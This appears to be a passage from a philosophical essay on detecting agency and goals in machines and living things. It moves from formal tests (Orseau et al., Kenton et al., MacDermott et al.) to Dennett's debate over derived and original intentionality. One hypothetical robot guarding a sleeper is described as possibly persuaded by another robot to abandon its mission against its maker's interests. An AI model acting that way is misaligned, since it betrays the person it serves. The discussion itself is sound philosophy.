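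Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that the thermostat's rule takes 20 bits to write down and its goal takes 21, and that either one predicts every click. Then

P(agent) = 2⁻²¹ / (2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²⁰) = 1/3.

If we used a slightly different language, in which the goal took 19 bits, the probability would be 2/3. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because both descriptions predict the same clicks.

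Suppose a chess program has 32 legal moves at every turn, of which four are good. The simplest hypothesis is that it picks a legal move at random. This takes hardly any bits to state, but recording which move the program made takes 5 bits each turn, since 2⁵ = 32. The agent hypothesis takes 30 bits to state the goal of winning, but only 2 bits each turn to record which of the four good moves the program chose.

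| Moves watched | Bits needed if it is a device | Bits needed if it is an agent | Odds in favour of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | About 1 to a billion |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Even |
| 40 | 200 | 110 | About 10²⁷ to 1 |

After the tenth move, each further move multiplies the odds in favor of the goal by eight. But the program's own code is also a mechanism that could explain the moves. If the code were a million bits long and predicted every move exactly, it would become the shorter description after about 500,000 moves. So the goal is the better explanation for any ordinary observer, but one patient enough to search through millions of bits of code would eventually prefer the mechanism.

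### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried their formula on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's direction depends on the kind of cell in front of it and the direction of its last move, which gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table gives the "surprise" of each path under the two hypotheses, device and agent. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable under the better hypothesis.

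| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed course for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
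| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The direct route to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The clumsy route to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The figure for the change of course assumes that agents can switch goals. If they had to stick to one goal, the surprise under the agent explanation would be 92.1, and a device would be the better explanation. An observer who assumes that agents never switch goals will therefore mistake some of them for mechanisms.

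The random path shows that the test can only compare the explanations it is given. Guessing at random among four directions 100 times would give a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or about 139, which is lower than under either hypothesis. The verdict that the wall-follower is a device has a similar weakness. Orseau and colleagues consider the objection that it wants to avoid walls, and answer that this is less appealing once we notice how simple the reactive rule is. They may well be right, but the experiment does not test this, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

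A deeper problem is how to count the complexity of planning. An agent description only has to state the goal, and the calculation of the best way to reach it adds nothing to the description's length. A device description has to include any calculation that the device performs. If a device can be any computer program, one possible device is a general-purpose planner plus a goal, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can never exceed the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising programs for their running time, which weakens this limit. They then warn that everything might start to look like an agent, and suggest doubling the penalty for goals to compensate. The behaviour doesn't determine the right penalties. They call the resulting probability subjective, and say that it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

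### What if the heater cooled the room?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. First, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by its behaviour, it is perfect for the goal of stopping the water, though nobody would say that it is trying to. Second, when a system has only two possible actions, the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

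They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

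0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The numbers are reversed, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it slips three-quarters of the time. If both things change at once, they cancel out and it should keep going right. A mouse with a mere habit of turning right would do so in all four cases.

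This suggests an experiment for finding agents in any system whose parts we can manipulate. We change how one part of the world works, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its policy changes. We can also find out what the system's goal is. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so we could tell that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

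Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by imagining that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is too cold, so the room gets colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it is not an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Similarly, they say that for most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished program, which no longer learns, is not.

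This helps explain where the thermostat's apparent good sense comes from, but the thermostat together with its creation process is a strange kind of agent. A doorstop together with its creation process also seems to qualify, because people would have designed doorstops differently if doors had been lighter. The designer, whom we already knew to be an agent, does all the adapting.

The definition can also exclude a living thing and include a machine. If a plover's broken-wing display is a fixed response, an individual bird would keep performing it even if foxes came to prefer healthy prey, and only natural selection would eventually change the species. The bird would then be in the same position as the thermostat. But an engineer could give a thermostat a small program that checks whether the room gets warmer after the heater starts and reverses the switching if it gets colder. The improved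 thermostat would count as an agent with respect to that change, though hardly anyone would think it much closer to a person. A simple system can adapt to one change, and the definition does not measure how many changes a system can cope with.

The two tests can disagree about the same machine. By Orseau and colleagues' test, AlphaGo's move-choosing network is clearly an agent, because its goal is much simpler than its mechanism. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is probably not one, because it would keep playing the same moves if the rules of go changed. Bennett's reason for expecting an animal to dig favours Kenton and colleagues' verdict, since he wanted a goal to support predictions about circumstances we have not yet seen.

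### A score instead of a verdict

Two members of the team behind the 2022 definition soon criticised it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the definition depends on labelling some features of a model as "mechanisms". The same mouse can be described with or without those labels, and the procedure finds an agent in one description but not the other. The procedure also gives only a yes or a no, which fits badly with Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees.

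They replace it with a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a single decision with n options, it is

score = max over β of E[log p_β(action)] − log(1/n).

Here p_β is the probability that an imaginary agent with the goal would choose the action, and E is the average over what the system actually does. β measures how reliably the imaginary agent picks the better option, and we choose the value that fits best. The second term is what we would get by guessing.

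Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, which gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two options gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any system with respect to something it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident.

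Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system has that goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a player has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They scored how well the official goal predicted the moves of the best possible player when the goal covered one, two, three and four squares. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively. The larger goals scored lower than the single square because more ways of moving around will reach a large target. When they instead scored whichever goal best fitted the player's moves, the result stayed between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its path better than the official goal did.

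A working thermostat also scores well on this measure. If it makes one choice between on and off, and always chooses correctly, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, because the measure compares a goal with random behaviour. Orseau and colleagues compared a goal with a simple rule instead, which made the thermostat a borderline case. From a high score we can therefore conclude that a system's success is no accident, but not that we need a goal to explain it. The chess program still scores higher than the thermostat, because a player who always picks the single best of 32 moves scores ln 32, or about 3.5, on every move.

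### Does everything have a goal?

MacDermott and colleagues admit their score depends heavily on which goals we consider. If a goal can mention the system's own actions, then anything that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score, because we can say its goal is to do exactly what it does.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, express this difficulty as a theorem. Their paper is part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, in which researchers study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent and leave open whether a true agent needs something more. Thermostats matter to this programme because we can ask in what sense they behave like agents even if the sceptics are right that they are not.

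The theorem concerns an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer describes an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The system's behaviour is optimal if it makes success as likely as possible. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system is the only optimal solution to some such problem exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic system, the observer can describe an environment in which any departure from the system's behaviour makes success permanently impossible. If a random mixture of behaviours were optimal, each behaviour in the mixture would have to be equally good, so the mixture could not be the only optimal solution.

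They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. The more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), names Orseau and colleagues as a target and questions whether their method could separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

The theorem is correct, but it is less damaging than this suggests. Orseau and colleagues do not count something as an agent merely because some goal fits its behaviour. They penalise every goal for its complexity, and the goal of doing exactly what one does is as long as a full description of the behaviour. It could not score better than the mechanical rule, because it contains that rule. The theorem does show that the test depends on how we measure simplicity, which was already its weak point. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that their work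 lacks a crucial part, a way to tell which attributions of goals are better, and they suspect that the answer involves limited memory and computing power.

### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

In 1970 the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Their proof did not quite establish this, and researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version, which applies directly to thermostats. Whenever a system keeps something within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

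Let X be the possible states of the thermostat, Y the possible states of the room, and G the set of acceptable combinations, for example those in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. The thermostat is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of combinations that the thermostat and the room never leave once they are in it. The belief that goes with a thermostat state x is then

ψ(x) = {y in Y : (x, y) is in R},

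which is the set of room states that can accompany x. Suppose, to take an invented case, that once the heating has settled down the room is always between 19 and 21°C while the contact is closed and between 20 and 22°C while it is open. Then a closed contact amounts to a belief that the room is somewhere between 19 and 21°C. McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs turns out to be provable, at least for this modest kind of belief.

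The theorem also applies to doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They put a detective at the other extreme, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as the clues come in. A two-state thermostat is close to the doorstop, with only one more state. Virgo and colleagues have no measure for the distance between these extremes, but their examples suggest that it depends on how much a system's internal states vary with its surroundings, which is close to Dennett's idea of rich links to the world.

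### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go a step further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They defend a version of the claim that there are no facts about agency until someone has made certain choices. They start from four conditions for agency proposed by philosophers and biologists. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment, and call the four commitments together a reference frame.

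If someone explores a dark room with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model. Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged this about their own procedure. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. We could say that its goal is 20°C, just as we could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill or to convince everyone that it is a rock. Whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on whether we count any change of output as adaptation or only a change of rule.

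Abel and colleagues are right that we have to settle these things before we can measure anything, but it does not follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. Bennett's condition gives us a reason to reject the broken thermostat's goal, since a single unchanging output leaves a goal with nothing to unify. We can call that condition part of a frame, but there is still an argument for it. The comparison with physics is also incomplete so far. A train's speed depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting one observer's measurement into another's. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they say that they have yet to provide a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim. They do suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which would bring their view closer to Dennett's.

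Researchers had not agreed on a definition of agency by 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, holds that agency comes in degrees and that "goal" and "belief" still need precise definitions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a formal minimum, which a thermostat fails. Others doubt that behaviour is the right test. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), we also need to know what a system could do under other conditions. The paper notes that modern thermostats use algorithms that predict temperature, so some theories based on a system's capacities would count sufficiently complex thermostats as agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adds that predicting a system from the intentional stance is different from finding the causes of its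 actions. Ned Block had made much the same objection with his example of a look-up table that behaves intelligently for the wrong reasons.

### Whose goal is it?

These tests are most useful for deciding when attributing a goal to a system helps explain its behavior. A goal adds almost nothing to the explanation of a wall thermostat but a great deal to that of a chess program, and the tests give reasons for this difference that do not depend on anyone's feelings about machines. None of the tests requires the system to be alive. Their formulas include actions, inputs, goals and features of the environment, but not what the system is made of, so a cell and a machine that behaved alike in the same surroundings would get the same result.

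For the same reason, we can't learn from the formulas whose goal it is. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an observer supplies the set G of acceptable states. If the system is a robot, they say, the observer may be its designer and G may be part of the specification. If it is an organism, the observer may be a biologist, and G may stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. The mathematics is the same in both cases. A program built to win at chess and a person who longs to win could play the same moves, and they would then get the same score.

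## Whether a machine's goals are its own or its makers'

Many philosophers would say that a chess program does not really have the goal of winning, even if it plays exactly as a person would. In their view, that goal belongs to the programmers, as does the meaning of everything inside the program. They conclude that no robot could be a genuine agent, however sensibly it behaved.

This objection depends on a distinction between derived and original (or intrinsic) intentionality. A thing has derived intentionality when it is about something because of the purposes of the people who made it or use it. Original intentionality belongs to things that are about something in their own right. Written words have only the derived kind. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, the sentence "Our mothers bore us", which could be a complaint about boredom or a remark about childbirth.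 We can't tell which from the marks on the page, so we have to ask whoever wrote them. A thought about one's mother, by contrast, seems to be about her without anyone having to interpret it.

The philosopher John Haugeland argued that some intentionality must be original, and the natural candidate for its source is the human mind. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post on whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind, quotes his comparison with a photocopy. The image on a photocopy may come from another photocopy, but it must eventually come from something that is not a copy.

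In 1985, Dennett found out how widely philosophers held this view when he suggested to Jerry Fodor that they start a discussion of error with a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug. Fodor answered at once that the case was irrelevant, because John Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. Fred Dretske had written that even the most sophisticated computers lack something "essential to membership in the society of rational agents". Searle himself, however, allowed that a machine with the right causal powers could think.

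### A coin detector in Panama

In the eighth chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett begins his answer with the machine that Fodor had dismissed, an American soft-drink machine with a coin detector. When someone inserts a US quarter, the detector goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain slugs also put it into Q, and now and then it rejects a good quarter. Nothing in the mechanism marks these as mistakes, though we call them that. A physicist's list of every object that produces Q would include those slugs alongside the quarters. The device detects quarters, rather than quarters-or-slugs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to.

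Now suppose that someone ships the detector to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the metal stock they used for US quarters. The two coins have different designs but the same weight, thickness and diameter, so a standard vending machine cannot tell them apart. In Panama the detector goes into the same physical state as before, but that state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

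Dennett agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that what the device's acceptance of a coin means depends on what somebody selected the device for. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, it identifies the first one correctly, even if nobody has reset its counter after ten years of American quarters. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and put it to work.

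Fodor could agree with all this, because to him the coin detector is only an artifact and talk of its mistakes is a metaphor. Dennett disagrees with him by applying the same rules to people. He imagines a man called Jones who goes to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. When Jones sees one, does he mistakenly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is one of the local animals? People who believe in original intentionality think there must be an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett thinks there may not be one, just as there is none for a detector that has reached Panama by accident.

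### The robot that guards a sleeper

Human beings are so much more complicated than coin detectors that this may seem unfair to Jones, so Dennett next considers an artifact much more like us. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years. You could build a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, roughly as plants do, but it couldn't move if someone decided to run a motorway through the site. Or you could copy animals and put the capsule inside a giant robot that moves away from danger and finds new sources of energy.

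The robot has to make its own plans, because you won't be awake to make them. Other people may have had the same idea, so it also needs to work out when to cooperate with their robots and when to compete. To do this it will almost certainly have to monitor its own states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Dennett thinks it would do well in a Turing test.

The robot's overriding goal is to preserve you, but it will form lesser goals. These may lead it into projects that last a century, some of them unwise. Another robot may even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one, so that it acts against your interests or destroys itself. You intended none of this, but according to the objection, the robot still doesn't really decide or plan anything, because all its intentionality comes from its job as your protector.

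Dennett replies that the story is already true of us. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as "survival machines" that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. Genes cannot gather information or act quickly, so they depend on bodies with brains, much as the sleeper depends on the robot. People can ignore what is good for their genes, as they do when using contraception. If the robot's intentionality is merely derived because it exists to serve a sleeper, ours must be derived too.

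### Which premises carry the weight

Dennett does not set the argument out in steps, and he leaves the last two implicit. With those added, it runs as follows.

1. What the coin detector's states mean depends on what somebody selected it for, and nothing inside the detector settles the matter.
2. Making an artifact more sophisticated does not change this, so if all artifacts have only derived intentionality, the survival robot does too.
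3. Natural selection made us to serve our genes in the same way, in every respect that matters here, as the engineer made the robot to serve the sleeper. (This premise carries most of the weight.)
4. Therefore, if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is derived as well.
5. We are genuine agents with goals of our own. (This premise also carries weight, because without it one could conclude that nobody is a genuine agent.)
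6. Therefore, having only derived intentionality does not stop something from being a genuine agent.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that people are genuine agents. Dretske questioned the claim that sophistication makes no difference. He wrote to Dennett that an artifact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when it was first made. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a training period, when a state is still getting its meaning, and a later period, when it can be mistaken, and he asked whether anything marks the change. Dennett added that if trial and error can give a state its meaning within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations. The outcome of this exchange matters little for artifacts, however, because even if Dretske is right, a designed machine can acquire intentionality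 that isn't merely derived if it learns.

The comparison between natural selection and an engineer is easier to attack. The two cases match in some respects and not in others:

| | The robot | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what benefits | The sleeper | Genes |
| Why the beneficiary cannot steer | The sleeper is unconscious | Genes cannot gather information or act quickly |
| Who or what does the designing | The sleeper, before going to sleep | Natural selection |
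| Whether the designer has reasons in mind | Yes | No |
| Whether new aims can conflict with the original one | Yes | Yes |

The person who designs the robot also benefits from it. Genes benefit from our bodies, but Dennett admits that they design nothing. He therefore moves the source of our intentionality from genes to natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing.

Dennett argues that natural selection can nevertheless favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm they beat. We can explain what a signal in an animal's brain is for in a similar way. Many animals, from fish to people, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg said that almost nothing in nature looks symmetrical in this way except another animal facing the viewer.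 So the signal means, roughly, that someone is looking at you, which gives a fish good reason to prepare to flee.

We could also say that the signal means only "symmetrical pattern", or that it means "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thinks that when several readings fit the facts equally well, none of them is the true one, because natural selection left no record that could settle the matter. Millikan also explains meaning by natural selection but does not share his conclusions. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she traces their disagreement to his view that the intentional stance, which always leaves the interpreter some freedom, is more basic than the design stance. So one can accept that selection gives our states their meaning without accepting that the meaning is indeterminate.

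### Two senses of "derived"

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defend the view that thoughts have content of their own. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2005), they argue that Dennett establishes neither that people lack original intentionality nor that the distinction between original and derived intentionality is empty. Adams gives the main reason in a comment beneath *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH*. He distinguishes causally derived content, meaning some process brought it about, from semantically derived content, meaning one mind imposed it on a symbol in another. Evolution produced creatures with thoughts, but it did not intend their thoughts to mean anything.

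Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, illustrate the difference in a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark. Nobody could have had a mental image of a car if nobody had invented cars, but the inventor did not decide what the image would be about. By contrast, they say, a community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender instead of a white one. We can't do the same with a pattern of firing neurons, because we have no way to pick out the right pattern before we know what it means.

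This is a good objection to Dennett's claim that our intentionality is derived "in just the same way" as a robot's. The engineer who built the coin detector had quarters in mind, but nobody had flies in mind when natural selection shaped the frog. Haugeland's definition, quoted in another comment beneath the blog post, makes the problem worse because it counts intentionality as derivative only if it comes from something else with the same content. Nothing in natural selection has the content "there is a fly", so by this definition the frog's signal has original intentionality, if it means anything.

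Fodor made a similar point in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), arguing that the intentionality of minds is quite different from whatever purposes we find in natural selection. Dennett answered in *Granny versus mother nature* (1996) that the chief beauty of Darwin's idea is that it explains how meaning can arise step by step from the meaningless. That may well be true, but it helps Adams more than Dennett, because if meaning arose from something that had none, nothing passed it on to us.

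This does not necessarily exclude machines. After two centuries, the survival robot might come to distrust a rival robot that someone built long after the sleeper lost consciousness. The sleeper has no thoughts about that rival and never assigned a meaning to any state that concerns it, so by Haugeland's definition the robot's distrust could be original too. Adams does not rule this out. He says that a machine with a mind would need symbols that are meaningful to the machine itself because of its own interactions with its environment, and not only to its programmers. This condition is demanding, but an artifact could meet it.

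Adams and Aizawa leave open how content first arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes attempts to answer this by looking at what causes a symbol to occur. These theories must separate the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from those that do not. Dogs may cause someone to think "dog", but so may a blow to the head, and the thought is not about blows to the head. Fodor's solution is that a cow seen in poor light makes someone think "horse" only because horses normally have that effect, whereas horses would have it even if cows did not. Dennett replies that this does not explain why the thought means "horse" and not "horse or anything that looks like one".

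Menary (2010) calls the lack of a worked-out theory a glaring hole in Adams and Aizawa's position. This lack also weakens the original objection to robots. Fodor's condition, for example, concerns only what would cause what, not whether anyone built the system. Someone who wants to exclude all artifacts would have to add a further condition and explain why it matters.

### Does natural selection design anything?

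Dennett was surprised by how readily philosophers dismissed the claim that we are survival machines, and in *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994) he protested that the biology behind it was not even controversial. Bence Nanay disagrees in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay 2006). No biologist doubts that evolution produced human bodies, but Nanay argues that Dennett needs natural selection to explain our traits in the way that a programmer's work explains what a program is for, and that this is far from certain.

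One of Nanay's arguments comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that selection eliminates but does not create. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait. She survives and passes the trait to her daughter, while the animal's brother, who lacks it, dies young. On Sober's view, the daughter has the trait because a mutation produced it and she inherited it. Her uncle's death is part of the selection process, but she would have had the trait even if he had lived.

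Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain such traits when it is cumulative, with each round changing what later rounds have to work on. This seems right for anything as complicated as a brain, since the many changes it required would be very unlikely to have come together in one lineage if earlier ones had not spread first. Nanay has argued against Sober elsewhere, but here he says only that Dennett's case depends on an unsettled dispute. He also concedes that selection might explain why human beings in general have minds even if it cannot explain why a particular person does, and that this would be enough for Dennett.

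Nanay's other argument grants that selection can explain traits, and turns on how we sort them into types. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that very corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. But natural selection did not select my heart. It selected my ancestors' hearts, so their history can give my heart a function only if my heart is the same type of thing. What makes it so? Nanay considers three answers:

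| What might make two organs the same type | Nanay's objection |
|---|---|
| They have the same function | Function is what we were trying to explain, so the explanation is circular |
| They have the same shape and structure | A fish's heart differs greatly from a bird's, and a malformed heart is still a heart |
| They come from copies of the same genes | An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg do too, yet one is a wing and the other a leg |

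Counting only recent copies would not save the last answer, because deciding what counts as recent brings function back in. An eagle's eye is the same type of organ as the ancient amphibian's eye, but its wing is not the same type as the amphibian's leg, even though the common ancestry is equally old in both cases. Nanay thinks the only difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but began to favour forelimbs for flying.

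I doubt that this reasoning is as circular as Nanay believes. We can say which effects helped an animal's ancestors to survive without first saying what their organs were for. We can then trace an organ back through its ancestors for as long as selection favoured the same effect, and call the organs in that line one type. Function would follow from the history instead of being assumed in it. Dennett is not alone in needing to answer Nanay, whose argument also counts against the ordinary biological claim that hearts are for pumping blood, if natural selection is supposed to make that claim true.

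Nanay calls a computer's intentionality derived because the programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. That is true of the coin detector, but only partly true of the survival robot. The engineer's work explains why the robot is supposed to protect the sleeper, but not why it later joined a particular alliance or took up a particular project. A robot that learns may therefore have some aims that are not derived in Nanay's sense. Nanay says he has not shown that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

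### Wants before Darwin

Jonathan Bennett accepts much of what Dennett says about intentional systems, but rejects the claim that we need assumptions about natural selection to say what an animal believes or wants. He argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that people explained one another's behaviour for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. They did so by observing what people and animals do in different circumstances. Such observation can reveal even mistakes, as when Bennett's fly-catching animal swallows a piece of bark.

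Bennett also finds the coin detector a poor model for living things. The meaning of the detector's states can change partway through its career, because it depends on what the Panamanian owners want from the machine and not on the machine's origin. An animal's states are supposed to get their meaning from facts about natural selection, which are facts about origins and do not change during the animal's life. Bennett's more serious objection is that the detector is too simple. It does so little that we have no basis for calling any of its states errors unless we consult its owners. This does not apply to animals with complicated behaviour, because their own actions provide the basis.

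Dennett (1993) replied in the same year, in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, that he had deliberately chosen an extremely simple device so that nobody would claim there was a deep fact about which coins it had misjudged. He was challenging his opponents to say what more complicated cases have that would supply such a fact, and he did not think Bennett had done so. When Bennett says that the idea of getting food unifies an animal's behaviour, someone else can always say that this idea is only a convenient label for a long list of separate reflexes.

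Dennett also denied that anything pursues goals in the perfectly principled way that philosophers mean by real purposes. He compared this ideal to a frictionless bearing, which engineers can approach but never build. Natural selection falls short of it because it can only choose among the variations that arise. Human engineers fall short too. Some have brilliant insights into why a design will work, while others work by habit and adopt a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. A mindless process and an intelligent designer therefore differ in degree, which gives Dennett some defence against the complaint that natural selection is too stupid to be a source of purposes.

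Bennett had argued that either evolution or individual learning could justify us in expecting an animal to pursue its goal in new ways. Dennett agreed, and in a brief parenthesis extended the point to artifacts. He seems not to have noticed how much this concedes. If learning is enough, a creature could have wants without having evolved. Bennett calls the idea of such a creature biologically lunatic but not confused. Dennett never answered the question about the centuries before Darwin, though his own account of the intentional stance explains them well, since someone who uses it to predict a chess computer does not ask where the computer came from.

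### A man made by lightning

Donald Davidson devised a more extreme test in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy there. Nobody can tell the difference. But natural selection did not produce Swampman, and at first he has learned nothing, which raises the question of whether he wants anything.

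Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, because he had never had the dealings with people and things that give words their meaning. Many philosophers who explain meaning by natural selection must reach much the same conclusion. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that they require the structures that produce a creature's thoughts to exist because of a process, such as selection, that gave them a function. Swampman's brain exists by coincidence. Surprisingly, Bennett is in a similar position, because he ultimately bases wants and beliefs on evolution or learning, and Swampman begins with neither.

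Dennett's writings conflict on whether meaning depends on history. When a coin detector arrives in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a coin there means nothing, and if the same rule applies to people, Swampman means nothing by his first greeting. But Dennett had said in 1981 that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense, and Swampman passes that test immediately. Near the end of the chapter about the coin detector, Dennett also remarks that what a thing can do gives us better grounds for saying what it is for than the history of its design does.

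The second answer is more convincing. If a car came towards him, Swampman would jump out of the way, and anybody who denied that he wanted to avoid it would miss the same thing as if they denied it of Davidson. The case is too far-fetched to settle what we should think of real animals, in which complicated abilities and a long history always go together. But it does suggest that the history matters because it produces the abilities, and that someone with the abilities but not the history would lack little that matters to agency.

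We can run the same test on the survival robot. Suppose lightning in a scrapyard produces an exact copy of it, with an empty capsule inside. Nobody made the copy for a purpose, so it has no derived intentionality. If the original failed to be a genuine agent only because its purposes came from a maker, the copy should have a stronger claim to be one, but few people who reject the original will accept the copy. They must think both robots lack something else, such as consciousness or life. They may be right, but then their real objection to the original was not that it had a maker.

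### How much the makers leave to the machine

If history doesn't decide whose goals they are, we need another way to separate the maker's contribution from the machine's. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett imagines a robot pushing a trolley through a supermarket and consulting a slip of paper covered in symbols. The robot explains that one line tells it to buy half a gallon of milk only if that is cheaper than two separate quarts, because quarts are easier to carry. If its engineers installed this rule, the note gets its meaning from them. But if they only made the robot sensitive to costs and left it to work out the rule from experience, it might later drop the rule. Dennett says that the more the engineers leave to the robot, the better its claim to be the "author" of its own meanings.

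On this view, ownership is a matter of degree and does not depend on whether the machine has a maker. The coin detector owns nothing, because people settle every question about what its states are for. The shopping robot may have made its own rule about milk, but it did not decide to go shopping. The survival robot can go further and abandon the mission its maker gave it, but in Dennett's example another robot persuades it to do so, and it may simply be serving that robot instead of its maker.

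If Dennett's argument succeeds, being designed does not by itself make an artifact a pseudo-agent. Adams and Nanay give good reasons to doubt that our intentionality is derived in the way he claims, but neither shows that a designed thing cannot have goals of its own. Dennett's argument does not, however, show that any existing artifact has such goals. It gives no reason to attribute new goals to the coin detector, for example. Even the survival robot, which nobody has built, starts with a single overriding goal that its maker gave it.

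## Torley's argument that only living things can be agents

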